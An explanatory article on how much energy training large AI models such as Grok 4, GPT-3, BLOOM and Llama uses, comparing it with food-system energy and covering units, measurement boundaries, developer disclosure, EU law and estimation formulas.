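# The energy used to train large AI models, compared with food production and other industries

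## What is being measured: training runs, energy and food systems

Before anyone can use an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, its developer has to train the underlying model, which takes a lot of electricity. Few people can picture how much, so commentators compare it with familiar things such as food production. Many readers therefore want to know whether training an AI model uses a lot of energy compared with growing the world's food.

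Training a single AI model uses far less energy than the world's food system uses in a year. A very large training run takes hundreds of gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours. The food system uses tens of thousands of terawatt-hours every year, and one terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours.

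But those two figures measure different things. The AI figure is the electricity used in one complete training run. The food figure is the fuel and electricity used each year for everything from making fertilizer to cooking. Correcting for one of these differences can change the ratio between the figures by a factor of two or three. Counting all AI instead of one model, or one person's food instead of the world's, changes it far more.

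### Training and inference

An AI model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. The software shows the model an example from the training data, compares the model's output with the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves to the next example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages. The first, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower material or reward it for good answers, which usually takes less computing. Here, a "training run" means any such computation, and the "final run" is the one that produces the released model.

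Inference is the use of a trained model to answer questions, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The total energy used for inference grows with the number of questions, whereas the final training run happens only once.

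Training needs so many chips mainly because it takes so much arithmetic. Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent training runs for frontier models (the most capable ones, or those that took the most computation) at around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) operations every second would need 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 3,200 years, so no developer can train such a model on one chip or even a few hundred. A hundred thousand of these chips would finish in about 12 days if they were never idle.

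The chips in a training run have to wait for one another because they all work on the same set of weights. Each chip takes a slice of the data and calculates how the weights should change. Then all the chips stop and exchange results, so that they start the next step from the same weights. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, describe the chips as computing, pausing to communicate and computing again in near lockstep, with a cycle every few seconds. A developer therefore can't spread the work over whichever computers are free. The chips need very fast links to one another, which is why a run usually occupies one enormous data center, though Google DeepMind has already trained models across several sites.

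### Power, energy and the units

This rhythm shows up in the electricity supply. According to Jensen and colleagues, a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while the chips compute and 7 megawatts while they communicate. Both figures are power, the rate at which the machines use energy at a given moment. To calculate the total energy the run used, one needs its average power and duration.

Power is measured in watts, and a watt-hour is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, an example from *Measuring electricity* by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. Similarly, a power station that supplies one gigawatt for a whole year (8,760 hours) produces 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours.

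Equipment seldom runs at full capacity all year. The West County Energy Center in Florida has a capacity of 3,777 megawatts, which would yield about 33 terawatt-hours in a year of continuous full output. It generated 20.3 terawatt-hours in 2021, about 61 percent of that, according to EIA's *Most combined-cycle power plants employ two combustion turbines with one steam turbine* (2022). Similarly, a "one-gigawatt data center" can draw at most one gigawatt, and its yearly energy use depends on how heavily the operator uses the machines.

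In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that the largest training runs drew more than 100 megawatts and that many runs lasted more than 100 days. A run that drew 100 megawatts for 100 days (2,400 hours) would use 240 gigawatt-hours. Newer runs are probably larger, since the power a frontier run needs has roughly doubled every year.

A megawatt-hour is a thousand kilowatt-hours, and a gigawatt-hour is a thousand megawatt-hours. According to Ostrovsky, an average American household uses around 29 kilowatt-hours a day.

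| Unit | Watt-hours | Joules | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt-hour (Wh) | 1 | 3,600 | four median text prompts to Gemini |
| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1 thousand | 3.6 million (3.6 megajoules) | an American household for 50 minutes |
| Megawatt-hour (MWh) | 1 million | 3.6 billion (3.6 gigajoules) | the same household for five weeks |
| Gigawatt-hour (GWh) | 1 billion | 3.6 trillion (3.6 terajoules) | 34,000 such households for a day |
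| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1 trillion | 3.6 quadrillion (3.6 petajoules) | a one-gigawatt supply for six weeks |

The table has a joules column because writers on food and industry often use joules, while writers on data centers nearly always use watt-hours. A watt is one joule per second and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so a kilowatt-hour is exactly 3.6 million joules and a terawatt-hour is 3.6 petajoules. The largest unit in common use, the exajoule, is a thousand petajoules, or about 278 terawatt-hours. American sources also use the British thermal unit (Btu), and a kilowatt-hour is about 3,412 Btu.

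### Electricity, final energy and primary energy

Figures in terawatt-hours are not always comparable, because some count only electricity and others count all primary energy. The world generated about 31,800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and consumed 177,000 terawatt-hours of primary energy in 2024. The primary energy figure is larger because people also use energy in forms other than electricity, and because power plants burn much more energy than they deliver.

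Our World in Data's *Primary, secondary, final, and useful energy* (2022) sets out the stages. Primary energy is energy as it comes from nature, such as coal before anyone burns it or oil in barrels. Final energy is what the user buys and receives: electricity at the meter, or diesel at the pump. In between come the losses in power plants, refineries and power lines. (Useful energy, the light from a bulb or the motion of a car, is smaller again, but it hardly enters into comparisons with AI.)

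Those losses are largest in plants that make electricity from heat. EIA's *What is the efficiency of different types of power plants?* explains how to calculate them by comparing the Btu of fuel a plant burns per kilowatt-hour with the 3,412 Btu that a kilowatt-hour contains. In 2020, US combined-cycle gas plants, which reuse their exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, burned an average of 7,146 Btu per kilowatt-hour, or 2.1 units of gas energy for each unit of electricity. Simple-cycle gas plants, which don't reuse that heat, burned about 10,000 Btu, or 2.9 units, and coal plants burn about three units.

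Solar panels and wind turbines burn no fuel, so statisticians have had to choose how to count their primary energy. Ritchie and Rosado (2026) explain in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* that the old practice was to count 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity as 250 terawatt-hours of primary energy, because fossil plants would have burned about that much to generate it. Since 2025 the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*, the main source for such charts, has counted it as 100. Nuclear electricity is still counted as about three times as much primary energy, to include the reactor's heat. Because of the 2025 change, shares of "world energy" in a 2023 article and a 2026 article may have different denominators.

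Data centers run on electricity, while farms depend largely on diesel and on fertilizer made from natural gas. If a training run's electricity came from gas, dividing that electricity by the food system's primary energy makes AI look two to three times smaller than it would with both measured as primary energy.

Ostrovsky's comparison for Grok 4 has this flaw. It equates the energy used to train the final version with a year's use by a town of 4,000 Americans. The calculation divides all the energy the United States consumes, 94 quadrillion Btu, by 340 million people. The result, about 81,000 kilowatt-hours per person, includes gasoline, factory fuel and the heat that power plants waste. The training figure, 310 gigawatt-hours, covers only electricity. Epoch AI believes that this electricity came mostly from mobile gas turbines. If those burned gas at the simple-cycle rate, the town should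 have about 11,000 people. The same electricity would supply about 29,000 American homes for a year, at 29 kilowatt-hours a day each. The arithmetic is right in all three comparisons, but only the last two use the same kind of energy on both sides.

### Food as a chain

allAfrica's *UN Forum Calls for Overhaul of Agrifood Systems* (2026) reports that UN officials at a February 2026 forum described food systems as including farming, fisheries, processing, transport, markets and consumption. Every stage uses energy. Factories use natural gas to make fertilizer, tractors and trucks burn diesel, cold stores and shops run on electricity, and households cook with anything from wood to electricity. *International Day of Clean Energy* (2026), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), puts food systems at about 30 percent of global energy consumption. The estimate of tens of thousands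 of terawatt-hours is based on that share.

Official energy statistics have no separate category for the food system. They sort energy use by sector, with fertilizer plants under industry, trucks under transport and stoves under households, so researchers have to add up the food-related share of each. Researchers also leave out the sunlight that crops absorb, much as the Energy Institute leaves the wind's kinetic energy out of its energy balance. The energy people use to produce food differs from the energy in the food, which is the calories on the packet. The two are easy to confuse because both can be expressed in joules.

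### System boundaries

Anyone measuring the energy used by a food supply chain or a training run has to decide where it begins and ends. Life cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal, calls this line the system boundary. *Environmental management* (ISO, 2020), an amendment to the international standard, defines the boundary by the criteria that determine "which unit processes are part of the system under study". Haverkamp (2026), in *System boundary*, notes that the results depend heavily on the boundary and that the purpose of a study dictates where it should run.

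Google's measurement of Gemini shows how much an energy figure depends on which equipment is counted. The AI chips answering prompts used 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours. The ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06, machines standing idle in reserve used 0.02, and cooling and other overhead used another 0.02. Counting only the chips therefore misses about 40 percent of the energy. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure using the narrower approach of earlier studies and got 0.10 watt-hours. Counting less equipment explains only part of that drop, because they also sampled prompts from only the most efficient tenth of their data centers. They attribute tenfold differences between published estimates for similar tasks to the lack of an agreed boundary for what to count.

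That work covered only inference, not training. Training raises the same questions about idle machines and cooling, but researchers must also decide whether to count the experiments and abandoned runs that came before the final one, and the energy factories used to make the chips. For food, the most important choice is whether to count energy only up to the farm gate or all the way to the kitchen. Setting a narrow boundary on one side and a wide one on the other can produce almost any ratio, but it can't reverse which side uses more energy when the comparison involves a single model.

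### One-off totals and yearly flows

A training run ends, so the energy it uses can be given as a single total. An industry uses energy continuously, so its use is given as a rate, such as terawatt-hours per year, and has a total only over a chosen period. People often leave out "per year" and compare a three-month training run with twelve months of farming as if the two figures measured the same thing.

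One way to compare AI with another industry is to use the total energy each consumes in a year. AI-focused data centers used about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of nearly 18 gigawatts. That total includes every developer's training runs and all inference, so it measures AI as an industry and can't be used to determine the energy use of any particular model.

Comparing a single training run with a yearly total can also mislead. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), by Hannah Ritchie, puts Grok 4's training at about 0.2 percent of those 155 terawatt-hours and offers this in support of the view that inference dominates AI's energy use. This is weak support because one final run is a small part of a year in which many companies trained many models and ran experiments the public never saw. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that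 training, experiments and inference each took roughly a third of AI's power. The 0.2 percent doesn't show that inference has pulled ahead since then, though it may well have, as the number of users has grown so fast.

The other approach is to spread the one-off total over the model's use. Ostrovsky's figure of around 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. That share depends on how many messages the model answers before its developer retires it, which nobody knows while the model is in service.

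## What developers have disclosed about training energy

The figure of 310 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4 is Epoch AI's estimate, and xAI has not published one. Developers of the most powerful models usually don't. They normally describe a new model in a technical paper or a "model card", a short document on what the model is and how they made it, but few of these documents give the energy used in training. Some give carbon emissions or chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour), from which a reader can sometimes work out the energy. Many give none of these. The published figures are mostly for models that are old, small or unusually open.

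### Energy figures for GPT-3 and BLOOM

The best-known figure is 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reported it. The team, from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, needed OpenAI's help with GPT-3 but could measure Google's own models directly. They got 86 megawatt-hours for the language model T5, 179 for Switch Transformer and 232 for the chatbot Meena.

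OpenAI had already published the total computation, 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It then told the team that each chip had performed 24.6 trillion operations a second during training, that the machines had drawn 330 watts per chip, and that the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) was 1.10. PUE is all the electricity a data center uses divided by what its computers use, so cooling and other overhead added 10 percent to the computers' electricity use.

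Dividing the computation by the speed gives 12.8 billion chip-seconds, or 3.55 million chip-hours. At 330 watts each, the chips would use 1,170 megawatt-hours, and the extra 10 percent brings the total to 1,287. The paper also lists 10,000 chips running for 14.8 days. The team took the number of chips from an Nvidia press release, but that number doesn't affect the total, because half as many chips would have needed twice as long. The total is a good estimate for the final run, but the team received the speed and power figures privately, so readers have to trust OpenAI's measurements.

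BLOOM's training energy is better documented. More than a thousand researchers built this open language model in a year-long project called BigScience, and trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The 433 megawatt-hours reported for its training is an estimate, though people often cite it as a measurement. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, multiplied 1,082,990 chip-hours by 400 watts, the rated power of the Nvidia A100 chips. Rated power is roughly the most a chip draws under sustained heavy work. They could not track the actual power throughout the run, and justified using rated power by saying that the chips were busy nearly all the time.

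BLOOM's developers measured the power drawn by the training cluster. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Turning on the servers without running any work added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109, for a total of 200. The background power was therefore 91 kilowatts, nearly half the total. The developers multiplied this by the length of the run and got a further 257 megawatt-hours, which would bring BLOOM's total to about 690 megawatt-hours.

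That sum is probably too high because it counts the chips' idle power twice, once in their rated power and once in the measurement of the idle servers. If the cluster drew 200 kilowatts for the 2,820 hours that the chip-hours imply, the run used about 564 megawatt-hours.

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, puts BLOOM's emissions at 27 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> on a grid that emits 0.057 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which works out at about 474 megawatt-hours. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) lists 520 megawatt-hours. The differences come mainly from how much of the data center each calculation includes. Published figures for BLOOM range from 433 to 690 megawatt-hours, a difference of about 60 percent, even though its developers were open about its training. That range gives a reasonable idea of how precise a disclosed training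 figure is.

GPT-3 and BLOOM each have about 175 billion weights, yet GPT-3 took two to three times as much energy to train, partly because BLOOM was trained on newer chips. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, also lists 1,066 megawatt-hours for DeepMind's Gopher and 324 for Meta's OPT, which is as big as GPT-3, though some of the figures in its table are inferred. The number of weights, which developers used to publish freely, is therefore a poor guide to training energy.

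Among newer open models, reported training energy for the OLMo family from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, ranges from 0.8 megawatt-hours for a tiny model to 157 for OLMo 2 13B. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues collect these and other figures in a useful table, but it needs checking. It lists Meta's Llama 7B at 356 megawatt-hours and 14 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>. Meta's paper assumed the US average of 0.385 kilograms of CO<sub>2</sub> per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 14 tonnes corresponds to 36 megawatt-hours, so the 356 appears to be too high by a factor of ten.

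### Chip-hours and emissions

Meta has disclosed more than the other large American developers. Its model card for Llama 3.1, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 39.3 million hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips, including 30.84 million for the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. The card also lists the power per chip, 700 watts, but not the total energy. Multiplying the hours by the power gives about 21,600 megawatt-hours (21.6 gigawatt-hours) for the largest model, nearly 17 times the GPT-3 figure.

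The Llama 4 card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, reports smaller runs of 5.0 million chip-hours for the Scout model and 2.38 million for Maverick. At 700 watts per chip, these runs used 3.5 and 1.7 gigawatt-hours. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues list the same 3.5 gigawatt-hours for Scout, the highest energy figure in their table. They put a question mark beside Llama 3.1 405B, although its energy can be calculated the same way.

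It isn't clear whether Meta's 700 watts includes cooling and other overhead. The cards define the figure as each chip's peak power "adjusted for power usage efficiency", which suggests that it does, but 700 watts is also the H100's rated power before any adjustment. If Meta left the overhead out, the results are too low for the data center as a whole, and if the chips averaged less than their rated power, the results are too high for the chips. These errors would partly cancel, but nobody outside Meta can tell by how much.

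The emissions on the model cards can't confirm the energy use if Meta calculated them from the same chip-hours and the same 700 watts, as it probably did. Llama 3.1 405B's 8,930 tonnes of emissions for 21,600 megawatt-hours works out to 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and the figure for Scout is 0.39. Both are close to the US average that Meta used in 2023.

When a developer discloses only emissions, readers need to know where the electricity came from to work out the energy used. Google reported total emissions of 131 tonnes for two of its small open Gemma models, but no energy figure. At the US average emissions rate, that would be 340 megawatt-hours. On the mostly nuclear French grid that BLOOM used, it would be 2,300. Estimating emissions from energy is just as sensitive to the electricity source. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which infers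 undisclosed details, estimated 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with published estimates of 50 to 80. The paper attributes the difference to its assumptions about the location and the electricity mix.

Some emissions figures can't be converted to energy use. Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3.1 by the "location-based" method, which uses the emissions of the local grid, and zero by the "market-based" method, which lets a company subtract the renewable electricity it has paid for elsewhere. Readers couldn't estimate energy use from a model card that gave only the market-based figure. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues want the location-based figure to be mandatory for AI services because, they argue, the market-based method lets companies under-report.

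DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At 700 watts per chip, that is nearly 2 gigawatt-hours. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the number leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 574,564 chip-hours for a small model trained on the Jean Zay supercomputer, about 5 percent of a year's work for the part of the supercomputer it used. The paper also reports 21.1 tonnes of emissions, including a share of those from manufacturing the machines. At the chips' rated power, the run would have used about 400 megawatt-hours.

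Two disclosures from 2025 received a lot of attention, but neither shows how much energy training used. The French company Mistral published a life-cycle study of its Large 2 model that reported emissions of 20,400 tonnes, but that figure combines training with 18 months of use, and readers cannot separate the two. Google's figure for a Gemini prompt covers only use.

| Model | What the developer made available | Energy of the final run |
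|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | energy | 157 MWh |
| Lucie 7B | chip-hours, emissions | about 400 MWh at rated power |
| BLOOM | chip-hours, rated power, cluster measurements | 433 MWh for the chips, perhaps 564 MWh for the whole cluster |
| GPT-3 | computation, chip speed, power and PUE | 1,287 MWh |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chip-hours | about 1,950 MWh at rated power |
| Llama 4 Scout | chip-hours, rated power, emissions | about 3,500 MWh at rated power |
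| Llama 3.1 405B | chip-hours, rated power, emissions | about 21,600 MWh at rated power |
| Grok 4 | no energy figure | 310,000 MWh, according to Epoch AI |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 14. Comparing a frontier model with food production means using either a published figure for a much smaller training run or an outside estimate for a frontier-scale run.

### How many developers disclose anything

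Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues sorted 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025, from a list maintained by Epoch AI, by whether their developers reported energy or emissions, released enough information for an outsider to estimate them, or did neither. No developer reported either figure directly before 2019, when models were small and few people asked about their energy use. Direct reporting peaked in 2022, at 10 percent of that year's notable models, then fell sharply. By the first quarter of 2025, most new notable models had no reported figure and too little information for an estimate. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 contributed to the decline by pushing developers from publishing research towards selling products.

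They also looked at traffic data published by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests, mostly from programmers, on to many companies' models. In May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure handled 84 percent of the text passing through it, and models with direct disclosure from their developers handled 2 percent. Of the 20 most used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure. OpenRouter's customers can choose between many models, including open ones, so the share with no disclosure is presumably higher among the general public, who mostly use ChatGPT and similar products.

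The other regular count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rated 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found an average score of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average fell partly because the team made the test harder, replacing 55 of the 100 questions and keeping only 9 unchanged. The number of companies that submitted reports about themselves also fell, from 14 in 2024 to 7.

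Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Meta disclosed emissions. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, earned the point for the energy used in the final training run. A company could also earn that point by stating that it lacked the figure and naming the supplier that had it, so these two may not have published a figure. Wan and colleagues add that the companies whose models took the most computation, by Epoch AI's estimates, are the most secretive about it.

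The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3. They don't cover anything these companies have released since.

Google has not disclosed how much energy it used to train Gemini, although in 2021 its researchers measured the energy use of five of the company's own training workloads, urged the whole field to publish such figures, and wrote that they were working to be more open themselves. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, told the index in 2024 that training its model had taken 570 to 760 megawatt-hours, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its next model.

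### Why companies keep the figure to themselves

The most common justification for not disclosing training energy is competition. This has some force, because a rival who knows the energy used and the type of chip can run the GPT-3 calculation backwards, from energy to FLOP, and estimate the run's size and cost. Wan and colleagues think that companies see their computing as a competitive advantage and hide it on purpose.

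Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues reply that companies in other competitive industries disclose sensitive information, such as the ingredients in food and the side effects of drugs. The comparison is fair, but it supports mandatory disclosure more than voluntary disclosure, since food companies print ingredients because all of them have to. If only one AI developer published its energy use, it would help its rivals and learn nothing about them in return. The examples of IBM and Writer don't settle the matter either, since neither company is racing to build the most powerful model.

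A better argument against secrecy is that in 2021 OpenAI gave the inputs for GPT-3 to a team made up largely of Google employees, with no obvious harm to its business, though GPT-3 was no longer new by then. Companies also discuss their overall power needs when they want more power. Anthropic has estimated that training a single frontier model will need five gigawatts by 2027, according to a Brookings Institution briefing, *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026). Secrecy probably hides less from rivals than from everyone else, because a competitor that runs its own giant data centers can make an estimate at least as good as Epoch AI's.

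Security is a less common reason for nondisclosure. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google cite it for some of what they withhold. However, both companies describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, which seems a more sensitive subject than an electricity total. An attacker would learn very little from a single number published after a training run.

The third reason is that no agreed method exists, which is true. Tanner and colleagues describe company disclosures as inconsistent: some cover use but omit training, some give a median where others give an average, and companies choose between the location-based and market-based methods for emissions. Software tools also give different results. Patterson and colleagues compared emissions estimates from two online calculators with their own results and found one off by factors of 0.53 to 1.64 and the other by 0.91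 to 2.42.

The engineering body IEEE is drafting a standard, P7100, for measuring the environmental impact of training and using AI. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) recommends the tools gathered by the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France and two United Nations agencies launched in 2025. Developers don't need to wait for a standard to calculate training energy. Patterson and colleagues call the calculation straightforward, because a developer already knows how many chips it used and for how long, and many cloud companies publish their PUE. The BLOOM figures differ by 60 percent, and readers can see why from the published calculations.

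Errors can be much larger when developers disclose nothing. In 2019 Emma Strubell and two colleagues estimated that a Google project to search automatically for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>, about as much as five cars emit in their lifetimes. Two years later, Patterson and colleagues, who included the people behind the search, put the real figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

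A factor of about five in that gap arose because Strubell's team deliberately assumed ordinary chips in an average American data center, while Google's were more efficient. The remaining factor of nearly 19 came from a misunderstanding. Strubell's team thought the search had trained full-size models, when it had used small stand-ins to save time. The team had to estimate the energy because Google's original paper didn't report it, and the details of the search were scattered over several sections of that paper.

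The wrong number continued to circulate after it was corrected, and many journalists applied the five-car comparison to training any AI model, although the estimate was for a search over thousands of small ones. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, including Strubell, read 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that were online in April 2025, and 9 repeated the claim. More than half said that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, or that it uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. They traced these claims to an offhand remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI, combined with a figure for searches that Google had published in 2009. Only 5 of the 100 articles called for caution or more transparency.

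Some developers have a more practical excuse, because they rent their computers and the cloud company has the electricity data. Under the index's rules, this counts as an answer, and a contract that forbids disclosure generally does too. Access to the data can't be much of an obstacle for Google, Meta or xAI, which train in their own data centers.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires developers to document training energy. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must include each model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation. A company that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Recent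 frontier models were trained with around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about ten times that threshold.

This documentation isn't public. A company has to show it only if asked by a national authority or the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies can also follow a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act. According to Tanner and colleagues, the code asks for the energy used in training and a benchmark of the computation needed to run the model. The regulator could therefore collect comparable energy figures for most frontier models while journalists and researchers still had to estimate them.

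The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025, including Grok 4, which came out that July, have until August 2027 to comply.

A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires large data centers in the EU to report their total energy use, water use and use of renewables. These are yearly totals for a whole site, so they don't show how much energy a single training run used. The directive doesn't cover data centers outside the EU, such as the one in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trained Grok 4.

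Tanner and colleagues found in April 2026 that technology companies in the United States faced few, if any, requirements to disclose, in a consistent and verifiable form, the energy they use to train models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, covers catastrophic risks and does not require energy figures. Internationally, companies can answer a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs on behalf of the G7. Of the first 20 responses, 18 mentioned energy or the environment, but the questionnaire lets each company choose its own measures.

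Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues want governments to extend existing climate-reporting rules to AI, with separate figures for each model. Separate figures matter because company-wide totals are too large to reveal the energy used by a single training run. Google reported using 12.2 terawatt-hours of energy in 2019, and a run the size of GPT-3's would have used about 0.01 percent of that.

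## How to estimate the energy of a training run

Outsiders can estimate the electricity a training run used if they know how many chips the developer ran and for how long. They multiply five numbers:

> energy = chip-hours × rated power per chip × server overhead × PUE × average share of peak power

Multiplying chip-hours by rated power gives the energy the AI chips would use if they ran at full power throughout. Server overhead adds the other computing equipment, and PUE adds cooling and electrical losses. Multiplying by the average share of peak power then lowers the total, because the equipment rarely draws its maximum. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) used this formula to estimate developers' electricity bills, and Epoch AI used it to estimate that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours.

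### Where the five numbers come from

Chip-hours vary far more between models than the other inputs do. If a developer publishes the number of chips and the length of the run, researchers can multiply the two, so 100,000 chips running for 100 days make 240 million chip-hours. Otherwise they have to work from press reports, remarks by executives or an estimate of the total computation. Cottier and colleagues put the uncertainty in their chip-hour figures at a factor of three.

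The manufacturer specifies a chip's rated power, also called thermal design power because it is the heat the cooling system must be able to remove. A chip can briefly exceed this power. Nvidia rates the B200, the H100's successor, at 1,000 watts.

Server overhead is the power drawn by everything in a server besides its AI chips. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight of these chips alongside ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. Nvidia rates the eight chips at 5.6 kilowatts together and the whole server at 10.2 kilowatts, a ratio of 1.82. Epoch AI applies this ratio to every model trained on more than one chip, including those trained on Google's chips, according to *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models.

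That ratio covers only the server. A large cluster also needs switches to connect thousands of servers. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the nonprofit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, gives 1,275 watts per H100 for the server alone and around 1,500 for a large cluster.

PUE can't fall below 1, and the biggest operators are already close to that. Google reports an average of about 1.1, and the other large cloud companies are typically under 1.3. Cottier and colleagues used 1.1 for those companies and 1.25 for everyone else, while Epoch AI's database assumes 1.08 for any model from 2025. These are all averages over time, which is what an energy estimate needs. Someone planning a power connection needs the ratio at full load, which is higher. Epoch AI estimates that it is about 1.4 for new AI data centers.

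The average share of peak power is the hardest factor to look up, because manufacturers don't publish it. Cottier and colleagues combined several sources and estimated 75 percent for graphics chips such as Nvidia's, but only 43 percent for TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself. Using 75 percent for a model trained on TPUs, such as Google's Gemini, would therefore overstate its energy by a factor of about 1.7.

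### Measurements of real training power

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports direct power measurements of a server with eight H100 chips at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In a stress test that pushed the AI chips and the ordinary processors as hard as possible, the server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts. That is 82 percent of its 10.2-kilowatt rating, so the rating includes a margin that the server never uses.

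*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) reports measurements taken during training, in which even the most demanding workloads averaged no more than 76 percent of the server's rated power. Multiplying the full rating by the hours of training therefore overestimates the energy by about a third.

These results fit the 75 percent that Cottier and colleagues chose, but they come from single servers. The average for a frontier run could be lower, because its chips regularly pause to exchange data.

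The formula can be tested on the whole cluster that trained BLOOM, though it was a small one of 384 chips. Epoch AI lists the cluster's peak power, calculated from the hardware, as 290 kilowatts. BLOOM's developers measured 200 kilowatts, which is 69 percent of that peak, so the formula's assumption of 75 percent would overstate the run's energy by about 9 percent.

GPT-3 appears to fit the 75 percent figure even better, but it isn't much of a test, because one source for that figure was the paper that published OpenAI's data on GPT-3. Those data imply an average of 3.6 megawatts, which is 76 percent of the 4.8-megawatt peak that Epoch AI lists.

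### Grok 4, step by step

Epoch AI starts its Grok 4 estimate from 246 million H100-hours and applies the other factors in turn.

| Factor | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | |
| Rated power of an H100 | 0.7 kW | 172 GWh |
| Overhead for other computing equipment | 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| PUE | 1.2 | 419 GWh |
| Average share of peak power | 0.75 | 315 GWh |

Epoch AI's published estimate for Grok 4 is 310 gigawatt-hours, or about 1.28 kilowatt-hours for every hour that one H100 runs. The same rate can be applied to other models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it raises the total from 21.6 gigawatt-hours, which counts only the chips, to 39, which covers the whole data center. Grok 4's run is then 8 times as large as Llama's instead of 14.

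Most of the factors in the Grok 4 estimate are general values for data centers with this kind of hardware. Epoch AI assumed that Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, uses the 700-watt version of the H100. It also assumed a PUE of 1.2 and an overhead of 2.03, which is larger than 1.82 because it also counts equipment such as switches.

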